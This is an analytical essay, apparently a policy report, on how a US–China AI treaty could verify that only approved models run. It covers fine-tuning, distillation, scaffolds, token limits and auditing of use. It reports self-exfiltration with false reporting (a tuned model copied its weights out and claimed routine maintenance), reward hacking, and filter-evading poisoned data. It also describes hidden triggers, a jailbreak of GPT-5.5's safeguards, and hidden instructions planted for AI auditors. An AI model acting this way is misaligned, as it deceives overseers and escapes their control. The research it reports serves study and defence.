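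*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately one-sided test at Anthropic. Researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and would pass a filter similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the filter, and it succeeded given enough attempts.

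Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) reports that each set had up to 5,000 examples, and that the team rejected a set if the filter flagged more than 10% of its examples or more than 100 in total (2% of a full-sized set). The team then tested whether the tuned model would sabotage a monitoring system, blame a colleague, try to preserve itself or plant faults in a program. Claude produced thousands of different sets over several runs. After training on the highest-scoring set, the model copied its own weights to an outside server in one test and reported only routine maintenance.

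The team acknowledges that Claude had full access to the filter, didn't have to imitate real training data and optimised the sets for this one game. Those caveats should reassure a company more than the parties to a treaty. Neither the United States nor China would trust a filter it couldn't examine, so a state that wanted to cheat would have its own copy to practise against, as Claude did.

Clarke's team found a different problem, which is that harmless data can become harmful when combined with other data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing a German word, in reply to prompts that included the name Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, in reply to prompts with other names or no name, the model answered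 in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and 0% of the time when it didn't.

More training on the first 5,000 lists had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many of them without the ordinary ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time. The team's explanation is that, without the ordinary lists for contrast, the training data doesn't show whether the German habit goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers.

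The effect also appeared when Clarke and colleagues trained models on bad conduct, using examples of an assistant gaming the criteria for its task, each with a prompt that asked for this. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. When the examples made up a fifth of the 970 in the training set and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The same model's rate under an ordinary prompt was 4.5%. The language experiments used two small open-weight models and data the team had constructed, so nobody knows how often this happens by accident.

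A simple register of approved data sets would not work. If the parties approved 50 sets one at a time, an operator could choose from about 10¹⁵ combinations of them, so approval would have to cover the exact mixture. It should also name the model, since *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the examples that cause most misalignment differ between models.

Better filters may help. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines each training example's gradient, meaning the adjustments that training on it would make to the weights, rather than its text. Examples on different subjects can push a model in the same direction, and an inspector could remove those that push it towards bad behaviour. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses the data, the model and the situations in which people will test it to predict problems before training. Its signals help to find harmful examples that OpenAI's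 fine-tuning filter missed. But its forecasts of misalignment are only "significantly better than chance", and a government would want them to be far more accurate before letting its rival tune a powerful model. The gradient method also needs access to the weights, so inspectors would have to run it somewhere they couldn't take the weights away.

Testing the tuned model afterwards is necessary but, as with any model, can miss problems that only certain prompts reveal. In Clarke's German experiment, a tester who never mentioned Michael would have found nothing, however many questions they asked. Astral Codex Ten describes a less artificial case from August 2026, in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find. This model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks but otherwise refused dangerous requests as reliably as the normal model. It complied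 with some dangerous requests only when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

### Weights that resist tuning

Fine-tuning would matter less if developers could make models that resisted it. One approach simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights until the tampering stops working. Early versions withstood the attacks their designers tried, but other researchers defeated them by changing details of the fine-tuning.

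Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better. For the 2025 Deep Ignorance project, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered material about biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

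That is impressive, but it amounts to only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of tuning. The MIRI draft would let anyone do 800 times as much without approval, an amount that 16 unmonitored H100s could complete in a week. Like other data filtering, the method can't help with existing models, and it is better suited to keeping out knowledge of biological weapons than of AI research.

Tamper-resistant weights would be most useful for open-weight models on unmonitored chips. On monitored chips, the whitelist already blocks tampered copies, unless the parties have decided to allow fine-tuned models.

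### Rules the parties could choose

The parties have at least four options, which they could combine:

| Rule | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No derived models | The hash of the main weights, and that the serving program loads no adapter | Customers lose a useful service, and developers can't repair conduct by training |
| A register of adapters | The hash of each adapter and of its parent model | Testers may have thousands of adapters to examine |
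| Tuning only at monitored sites, on approved data, followed by new tests | The data, the training and the result | Harmful data can look harmless, and tests can miss its effects |
| A cap on tuning compute | The amount of work done on each model | Small amounts of tuning can change conduct |

A ban on derived models is the easiest rule to enforce and would suit the first months of a treaty. Many customers could make do with good prompts instead of fine-tuning. But a ban has a safety drawback, because further training can make a model better as well as worse. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to correct faults such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of fault they targeted and largely preserved the models' general ability. Under a ban, each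 corrected model would have to go through admission as if it were new.

A register makes each adapter identifiable but does not show whether it is safe. If customers register 10,000 adapters, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and tests catch nine in ten of the dangerous ones, one dangerous adapter would still get through. Operators can also apply several adapters at once, and 10,000 adapters would make about 50 million pairs to test, so the serving program should accept only one adapter at a time.

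Tuning at a monitored site would give the parties more evidence. It might work like this:

1. The customer submits the complete training set, and the site's equipment records its hash.
2. The site loads a listed model and checks its root.
3. An approved program trains an adapter, using a recorded random seed so that others can repeat the work.
4. Equipment that both sides trust hashes the adapter and creates an entry linking it to the parent model, the data and the training program.
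5. Testers repeat the parent's admission tests and add some on the customer's subject.
6. The adapter goes on the list for use with that parent only.

Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the training steps if they had the values from which each step started. For an adapter with 0.32% as many numbers as the main model, these values would take up roughly 30 GB instead of 10 TB, so the site could save far more of them. However, the customer would have to let foreign inspectors handle its data, and a hospital or an arms manufacturer might prefer to go without a fine-tuned model.

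A sensible compromise would be to mark each entry as tunable or fixed. Before marking a model as tunable, testers would try to make it dangerous, using a tuning budget that should be well above the limit for customers, because a cleverer customer might find something the testers missed. Customers could then tune the model up to their limit with few formalities. A model whose safety depends on refusals would almost certainly fail this test and stay fixed, while a weak model might pass.

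### Changing behaviour without changing the weights

A user can also change what a model does by changing its input. A long prompt with hundreds of worked examples can teach it a task much as fine-tuning would, but the effect lasts only as long as the conversation. Programs with stored memory make the effect last longer by saving notes and adding them to later prompts. The MIRI draft doesn't restrict any of this, because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes fine-tuning but excludes methods that don't change the weights, giving prompting as an example. A whitelist that covered scaffolds could restrict fixed prompts, but it could hardly approve every document a user might paste in.

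Other methods act inside the model. Each layer represents every token as a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers. An operator can add a fixed list *v* to these numbers at one layer, turning *h* into *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. With the right *v*, this can make the model more formal or more willing to comply. The list takes up 20 kB, and the weights file still matches its hash. A related method fills the model's stored intermediate results (its KV cache) with trained values, as if the model had already processed a prompt. At 30 kB per token, values for a hundred tokens would take up 3 MB.

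The serving program's hash is the main defence here. An approved program should accept only text (or images and sound, where the model takes them) and calculate every internal value itself. As a second check, auditors can replay the recorded text through the listed weights, and they won't get the same answer if someone altered the model's internal activity. A long prompt passes that check because it is part of the record, so auditors would have to read it to discover its purpose.

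### Models that go on learning

A whitelist relies on a model's weights staying the same between releases. Developers would like models that learn while they work, as employees do, and some designs do this by updating the weights during use. A model that updated its weights every hour would have 8,760 hashes in a year. If 1,000 copies each learned from their own users, there would be nearly 9 million.

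Such a model would also reach the limits on training. Suppose a rack equivalent to 100 H100s runs at half its top speed and uses a tenth of its computation for learning. It would reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in 23 days and the cap of 10²³ FLOP in about 230. If 200,000 chips combined their updates in one model, they would reach the lower limit in 17 minutes and the cap in under three hours.

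The parties could list the starting weights and the learning program instead of the resulting weights. To check one answer, an auditor would then need the weights that produced it and, to trust those weights, a record of everything the model had learned up to then. Worse, the model in use would no longer be the one the testers approved, and users could change its behavior, deliberately or not, through what they taught it.

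A treaty would do better to let models learn only by writing notes in plain text, which auditors can read and operators can delete. A weaker alternative is to reset the weights to the listed version every night, perhaps as part of a memory wipe. That would limit how far the model could drift, but would lose most of the benefit of learning.

### Models trained on a listed model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher". A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and an inspector with both files could usually tell that they were related by comparing the weights. A student may differ from its teacher in size or design and share none of its weights. The parties should therefore examine it as a new model, even if all the answers it was trained on came from a listed model.

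The teacher's approval doesn't carry over to the student, because the student can learn much of the teacher's ability without the refusals or filters that made the teacher acceptable. The student may also pick up habits that nobody can see in the answers it trains on, as in the German experiment, where the student learned from lists of numbers. Research before Clarke's found that this hidden transfer happens only when the teacher and student started from the same weights. Habits that show in the text can transfer without shared starting weights.

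Clarke and colleagues point out a further risk when developers distil several specialised models into one. If one of these teacher models misbehaves, its subject could become a trigger, with the student misbehaving only on that subject because the other teachers' answers are clean. Tests that left out the subject would miss the problem. Removing templates and tags that identify the source of each answer might help, but the team hasn't tested this.

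Scher suggests that a treaty could limit the amount of AI-generated text in training data, or restrict which models may produce it. Inspectors could use AI detectors to look for such text, once there are reliable ways to prove what data a developer used. These checks work only where inspectors can see the training.

A whitelist can keep an unlisted student model off monitored chips, but it can't stop someone from collecting a listed teacher model's answers and training a student on hidden chips. Companies already have trouble preventing this. Thezvi's newsletter reports fraudulent distillation on a massive scale, with Astra as the new favourite target. A billion tokens of training data would take a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. That is 0.006% of one day's traffic at a data centre that handles 17 billion requests a day, and a state could spread the requests over thousands of accounts.

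## Scaffolds, tools and permitted uses

A listed model can do far more in one setting than in another, even if nobody has touched its weights. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. To make it carry out a long task, a developer puts it inside a scaffold, also called a harness, which works in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the tools it may use.
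2. The model writes a command, for example to run a test on a program.
3. The scaffold runs the command, usually on an ordinary computer, and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next command.

The scaffold also controls what is cut when the text gets too long, what happens after an error and when to stop. A hash of the weights does not record any of this, and it does not limit how long the model reasons or how many copies work on the same job.

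### Same weights, different scores

In 2023, Tom Davidson and his colleagues estimated that most techniques of this kind improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. They studied much weaker models than recent ones, for which direct measurements now exist.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several scaffolds, on tests that included hard command-line tasks. *Claw-Eval* (2026) varied how much two models could reason before answering. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, had many copies of one model work together for six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The weights stayed the same within each row below:

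| Model and task | Settings compared | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 63 command-line tasks | PI scaffold, OpenHands scaffold | 30%, 57% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra, the same tasks | PI scaffold, OpenHands scaffold | 60%, 49% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 161 general tasks | Low, high reasoning budget | 32%, 56% | *Claw-Eval* |
| GPT-5.4, the same tasks | Low, high reasoning budget | 58%, 60% | *Claw-Eval* |
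| GPT-5.6 Sol, five large programs | 1 copy, 128 copies | 19%, 29% | Zhan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those programs | 1 copy, 1,024 copies | 34%, 55% | Zhan and colleagues |

The scaffold that suited GPT-6 Astra best was the worst for Claude Opus 5, so testers can't pick one scaffold as the strongest for every model. Ordinary design details can cause these differences. For example, PI puts no time limit on commands, so a hung command can leave the model waiting until the test ends, but GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits.

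Gaps as large as Claude's are unusual. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three popular coding scaffolds and also reran each one unchanged. Where they had enough data to bound the difference between two scaffolds, it was at most 2 to 5 points. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. But they also found gaps of 8 to 14 points for particular models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a programming test in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. A treaty body has to worry about these exceptions because a cheat would look for the best scaffold.

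Weak models may gain the most from scaffolds, which is a problem if the parties listed a model because it was weak. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that the performance of models with lower average scores varied more across seven scaffolds, although this pattern disappeared when it counted only fully correct work.

The token budget can matter even more than the scaffold. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, let models use up to 50 million tokens on each cybersecurity task instead of 2.5 million. At an 80% success rate, the best models went from completing tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours to completing tasks that would take about 14. On one simulated network attack, no model could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens.

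Extra tokens don't always help. Scores on a set of health questions stopped rising within the usual token budget, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found a negligible gain for one model on a cybersecurity test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that using more tokens raised scores on attacking computers but not reliably on investigating attacks. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. Much of AI research can be checked this way, since a researcher can often run an experiment and see whether the score went up.

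Scaffolds also affect how a model behaves. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases involving banking rules. One model handled 94% correctly in a scaffold that included a reviewer, but 82% when it had to search for the rules. Safety test results from one scaffold may therefore not hold in another.

### Listing whole systems

The most direct response is to list the scaffold along with the weights, as Cankaya's rules would. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) supports this on measurement grounds, as it suggests treating the scaffold as part of what is being tested if people will use it with the model.

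A verifier often cannot inspect the scaffold directly, because it runs on the customer's laptop, far from the monitored chips. A network tap records only the text that reaches the chips. Many scaffolds send the same instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and an auditor could compare these with the listed version. But a different program could send the same opening text and then use the answers differently. To be sure which scaffold is in use, the parties would have to require every scaffold to run inside a monitored data centre, where inspectors could see the program and the files it opened.

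Developers would lose the freedom to write their own agents and would have to wait for approval of every change. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular scaffolds have more than two new releases a day, which would mean over 700 applications a year for each scaffold.

It isn't clear what counts as a scaffold. Zhan and colleagues got 1,024 copies of a model to cooperate mainly by giving each the same written instructions, plus a shared file store and a chat program like those in any software office. A list of approved agent programs would not cover this setup unless it also covered prompts. Listing whole systems therefore seems practical only for a few fixed products, such as a chatbot that has no tools and runs entirely in the data centre.

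### Testing with a safety margin

The parties could instead list only the weights, but admit a model only if it stayed well below the dangerous level when tested in several strong scaffolds with a large token budget. At the data centre, a verifier would still need to check only the weights and serving program. Developers could build whatever they liked around a listed model, but they would lose access to models that are safe in ordinary use but might be dangerous when experts use them.

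Testers can afford to try several scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 cost about $20 per task in PI, or roughly $1,300 for all 63 tasks. Choosing the margin is harder. Suppose the parties want to exclude any model that can do research tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that a cheater can use 20 times as many tokens as the testers. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, using 20 times as many tokens let models complete tasks seven times as long. If research followed the same pattern, the testers would have to refuse any model that could do tasks longer than about six hours in their own tests.

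The margin would have to grow over time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens and someone may invent a better scaffold after the test. It also can't fix the general weakness of evaluations, that a model may be hiding what it can do. Still, this option requires the least work from inspectors and ordinary developers, and it would work well for models that are far too weak to be dangerous, though today's best models would probably fail.

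### Limits on tools, tokens and copies

A treaty could allow stronger models but restrict how people run them. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of inference among the things a verifier might check.

A ban on tools would be hard to enforce because the model only writes a command, and the customer's computer carries it out. A data centre could refuse to run tools itself, and inspectors could confirm that from its network connections, but it couldn't stop a customer from copying a command out of an ordinary answer and running it. Blocking every answer that looked like a command would make the model nearly useless to programmers.

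An enforced token limit can strongly affect how well agents perform. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents passed one of eight attempts at two engineering tasks when they could write up to 115,000 tokens. When the enforced limit was 230,000, they passed four of four, even though their instructions still gave the lower figure. The samples are very small, but the results are consistent with the larger studies.

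A scaffold can get around a limit on a single answer by asking the model to continue. One scaffold that Li and colleagues tested did this automatically in 100 runs, 48 of which went on to earn at least some credit. The limit would therefore have to cover a customer's total daily use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. A daily cap of $100 would not affect most chatbot users but would cut that researcher's use by 96%. It would also hurt programmers and scientists in other fields.

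To enforce such a cap, the verifier would need to know which requests came from the same person. A dishonest operator could split one researcher's work among 24 invented customers, so the verifier would need some proof of identity for each account.

Limiting the number of copies mostly buys time. When Zhan and colleagues increased the number of copies from 128 to 1,024, the score on their most closely studied program rose only from 51% to 55%, so cutting a cheat's copies by seven-eighths would do little damage. Smaller teams were slower, though. It took 128 copies half an hour to pass 30% of the tests, while 32 copies took up to an hour and eight took up to an hour and a half. *AIRA_2* (2026) uses a formula for AI research agents that has the same trade-off:

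*P*(*N*, *t*) = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* log(*γt* + 1) log(*βN* + 1).

*P* is the score, *N* is the number of agents, *t* is the time they work, and the Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. Each extra agent adds less to the score than the one before, and a smaller team can compensate by working longer. The researchers chose the formula to have these properties, so it describes the trade-off without proving it.

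A verifier can easily count the chips serving a model, but the total doesn't show who is using it. An operator with permission to serve millions of customers could quietly give a thousand copies to one research team. To detect this, the parties would again have to trace requests to their users.

### Checking uses instead of software

The remaining option is to forbid certain uses without restricting scaffolds or budgets. Developers could then build any agent they wanted, but a person or program would have to review how they used it.

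AI companies already try to restrict how their models are used. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards that refused risky cybersecurity requests unless the user had been vetted. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a general method for getting past the safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version. A treaty inspector would also have to check whether the filter works and whether it is the one in use.

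Cankaya regards using a listed model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. Most other violations require the operator to falsify something, so an auditor who picks the right record will find the mismatch. When a listed model is used for forbidden work, every record is accurate. The weights are on the list, the serving program is approved, and the replay reproduces the recorded answer exactly. The violation lies only in the meaning of the text, and an auditor can read the relevant record without seeing anything suspicious.

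Suppose a share *f* of the answers is forbidden work and a reader recognises such work with probability *d*. The chance that *n* random checks catch any of it is

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

Exact replay makes *d* close to 1 for a false record. If forbidden work is well disguised, *d* might be close to zero, and even a very large sample would find little.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules about models and uses both pose serious problems, and proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. A treaty could combine this with a whitelist. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An auditor who knows what a team is working on may notice something that can't be seen in any single conversation.

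### AI research as a test case

The MIRI draft would ban much AI research, so it matters how much of that research a listed model could do. If the list included today's best models, they could do a lot of it.

In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for serving models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement.

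People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

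That weakness may not last. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments on eight AI research tasks, with a separate coding agent carrying out the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. The test covered only experiments on a problem that someone else had chosen, but designing those is a large part of a researcher's job.

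Scher proposes running classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, on all the prompts, tool use and answers of any model capable of banned research. He thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the uses their existing classifiers detect, but that proving to outsiders that the classifiers cover everything would be much harder. Cankaya's taps would help with that proof, because auditors could run the classifier on recorded traffic instead of relying on the operator's own filter. The method would still miss inference on unmonitored chips, and inference needs relatively few chips.

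A more basic weakness is that users can disguise their work. A team could ask for help speeding up a program that multiplies tables of numbers without mentioning that it trains a language model. It could also rename everything in the code so that it appeared to forecast the weather, or divide a project into pieces that each looked like ordinary programming. GPT-6 Astra made about 41 calls per task in one of Li and colleagues' scaffolds and 189 in another, so an auditor who reads a single answer sees only a small part of the work.

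If the auditor is an AI model, the text could also contain hidden instructions telling it to report that nothing is wrong. Cankaya lists resistance to such instructions as an open problem. As with filters for training data, a cheating state could test ways to evade the inspection software on its own copy, though later searches with better software might still catch it.

A rough calculation shows how easily a project could hide. In the cheaper scaffold, GPT-6 Astra cost about 11 cents per call, so $2,400 would buy about 21,000 calls. If 100 researchers on a secret team each made that many calls a day, the total would be 2.1 million, or 0.012% of the 17 billion daily requests at Cankaya's reference data centre. With 3,000 random checks a day, the team's work would be checked about once every three days. If the classifier recognised half of the disguised answers, it would raise a correct alarm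 every five or six days. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent answer in 1,000, it would raise three false alarms a day, or about 16 for every correct one.

Checking more answers would not improve that ratio, because correct and false alarms would increase together. It would also take a lot of computing. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that OpenAI's monitoring of risky work can use about 20% as much computing as the inference it checks. At that rate, checking inference on 200,000 chips would take another 40,000 chips.

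Grouping the alarms by customer is probably the best way to make checks on use effective. False alarms should be spread thinly over millions of people, while the secret team's accounts would set off the classifier repeatedly. A classifier that is poor at judging single answers could then be quite good at finding a large project, unless the operator kept moving the work between accounts. However, the auditing system would have to follow individual customers over time.

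### What happens to users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political opinions. Under a use blacklist, a system partly controlled by a foreign government would read a sample of these conversations.

Cankaya's design keeps the text inside the data centre and releases only an agreed verdict. He cites Agentic Witnessing as a possible model for the software. In that scheme, an AI auditor reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible replies, each check releases at most two bits, so 3,000 checks a day would release at most 750 bytes.

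Even very short replies can reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among a million. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and randomly select which records the auditor reads. To group alarms by customer without identifying anyone, the sealed room could keep the tallies internally and report only when one account passed an agreed threshold.

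This protection is most likely to fail when there are false alarms. Three a day would be about 1,100 a year at one data centre, and the parties could settle some of them only by having a person read the conversation. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses how customers use Claude and shows staff only general summaries. Cankaya notes that Anthropic deliberately doesn't let Clio's results trigger automatic enforcement. A treaty body should be at least as careful before it accuses a government.

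The parties could also exempt most people from auditing. Serious research takes long sessions with tools, so the auditors could ignore accounts that use less than, say, $10 worth of AI a day. Each secret researcher would then need 240 small accounts to stay under that limit, and checking that customers are real people would have a good chance of exposing them. Most of the text left to audit would come from AI agents and their tools. Scher observes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring human researchers.

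None of this protects users from their own government. The operator has to store the original text so that auditors can request it later, and the police or a thief could try to get it too. Deleting records after a month would reduce that danger, but auditors could no longer search older records with better software. A government might also press for vague additions to the blacklist, such as "harmful rumours", and if the system released only verdicts, the public would not know what it was searching for. The parties should publish the blacklist and the auditors' questions. This would make evasion a little easier for private users, but a cheating state would already know the questions.

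## Models that are not on the list

Hospitals, weather services, social media companies and armies run AI models that have little to do with chatbots. A whitelist covering them all would be enormous, so the parties would have to exempt some. Other unlisted models will run without permission, on chips that inspectors don't monitor. The parties need to consider the two groups together, because the more computing is hidden, the less they can safely exempt.

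### Small models

Small models are the easiest to exempt, but treaty proposals differ on what counts as small. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. These proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Three also set a size above which a cluster needs monitoring or a licence: 16 H100s in the MIRI draft, and the equivalent of roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s in the other two.

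The limit affects how many models the treaty body would have to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that, if trends continue, developers will have released about 165 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% confidence interval 103 to 306). Only about 81 would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148). Setting the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁵ would roughly halve the number of models to examine, but dozens of fairly capable models would then need no approval.

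A cluster too small to break a training ban may still be large enough to undermine a whitelist. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored have 1.28 TB of memory in total, enough to hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens per second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume for a busy cluster, the 16 chips could run 640 AI agents at 50 tokens per second each. A cluster this small would probably manage much less, but even a tenth of that throughput would keep 64 agents running continuously.

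On monitored chips, inspectors could check the size of a weights file more easily than the amount of computation that went into training it. But they would have to limit the total size of the unlisted files in a rack. An operator allowed any number of models with 10 billion weights could load 100 specialised ones and add a router to choose between them, making a system with a trillion weights.

### Recommendation systems and the November export rule

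Social media companies and online shops use many AI chips to decide what to show people. They often retrain these recommendation systems every day, so the hashes would be out of date almost as soon as the treaty body approved them. An exemption based on a model's purpose would avoid this problem, and the United States has just added one to its export controls.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security.

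*Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the exemption requires an online report and covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, it doesn't cover systems that generate new content or contain models able to do so.

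That last condition would be useful in a treaty because it would stop a company from putting a chatbot inside its recommender and calling the whole system exempt. But an inspector can't see what a system was "designed" for, and a rival government wouldn't rely on the operator's report. A better test would restrict what data can leave the rack. Choosing ten items from a catalogue of a million takes about 200 bits, whereas a 1,000-token answer can carry about 17,000. If the tapped cable carried only item numbers, the operator would find it awkward to serve a chatbot over it. Some hidden messages could still get through, because a popular service sends so many recommendations.

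Other scientific and industrial models could qualify in the same way. A weather model takes in atmospheric measurements and returns a forecast, and its serving program need not accept anything else. But a category as broad as "scientific" would include models that help design viruses, so the parties would do better to exempt particular tasks.

The American rule governs who gets the chips, not which models run on them, so it is far from a whitelist. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold, 12 million units of "total processing performance", equals about 750 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for 16 chips, 750 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's main training limit in about 15 days. A data centre can rent out that much computing to Chinese companies without triggering the new requirement, whatever models they run.

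Chinese companies have been using American chips abroad for years. They couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced ones, but renting time on them in other countries appeared to be lawful, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Data centres in South-East Asia grew to meet the demand, so American chips there have presumably been serving Chinese models. Even under the new rule, a non-Chinese company could apparently use American chips to serve a Chinese open-weight model to customers outside China. The rule also repeals an earlier American control on exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

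### Laboratories and armed forces

Every new model is unlisted while testers decide whether to list it. Safety researchers also need to run models that nobody should list. Under Plan A, they would deliberately create misaligned models, under very tight controls, to see what the models do. Neither size nor purpose is a good basis for exempting this work, because the models may be large and the purpose may be to study dangerous behaviour.

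For research, it would be better to exempt specific places from the whitelist. The parties could approve a few laboratories with a fixed number of chips, no internet connection and inspectors at the door. Researchers could run any model there, but they couldn't offer it to the public or remove the weights. The main danger is that researchers would use an unlisted model for forbidden work, so the number of chips should be small.

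Military models are harder to whitelist, because neither superpower is likely to give its rival's testers access to a model that plans air strikes. Governments also often exempt military systems from ordinary regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. A similar exemption in a treaty could make the whitelist almost useless, because a state could describe any research project as military.

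The parties could instead allow each state a quota of military chips, which inspectors would count without looking at what ran on them. The exemption for small models could cover those inside drones or missiles. The quota would have to be tiny, because even 1% of the world's 20 million or so AI chips would give each superpower about as many as Cankaya's reference data centre has.

| Basis of the exemption | What inspectors would check | How an operator could abuse it |
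|---|---|---|
| Size | The total size of unlisted weights in each rack | Combine small models, or wait for small models to become dangerous |
| Purpose | What enters and leaves the rack, and a sample of the work | Present a general-purpose model as a narrow tool |
| Place | The number of chips and their connections | Do forbidden work inside the approved site |

### How many chips might escape monitoring

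Exemptions are at least under the parties' control. They have less control over chips they don't know about.

Plan A estimates that a state might hide 1.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Those figures imply that between 1% and 1.5% might escape monitoring, or 200,000 to 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the planners write that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they still have "substantial uncertainty".

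The number of chips in secret projects could be higher than Plan A's figure, because ownership records are incomplete. The total of 20.2 million chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That would be 5% of the total and over three times Plan A's figure, although a chip with an unknown owner isn't necessarily in a secret project.

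These remainders are very uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as many as were supposedly missing. A treaty body could estimate the remainders more accurately than outside researchers, because it could demand sales records from manufacturers and customers.

Records alone may not be enough, because chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Customs data also have gaps. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. China could declare its smuggled chips if it joined a treaty, but the United States would struggle to check that it had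 declared them all.

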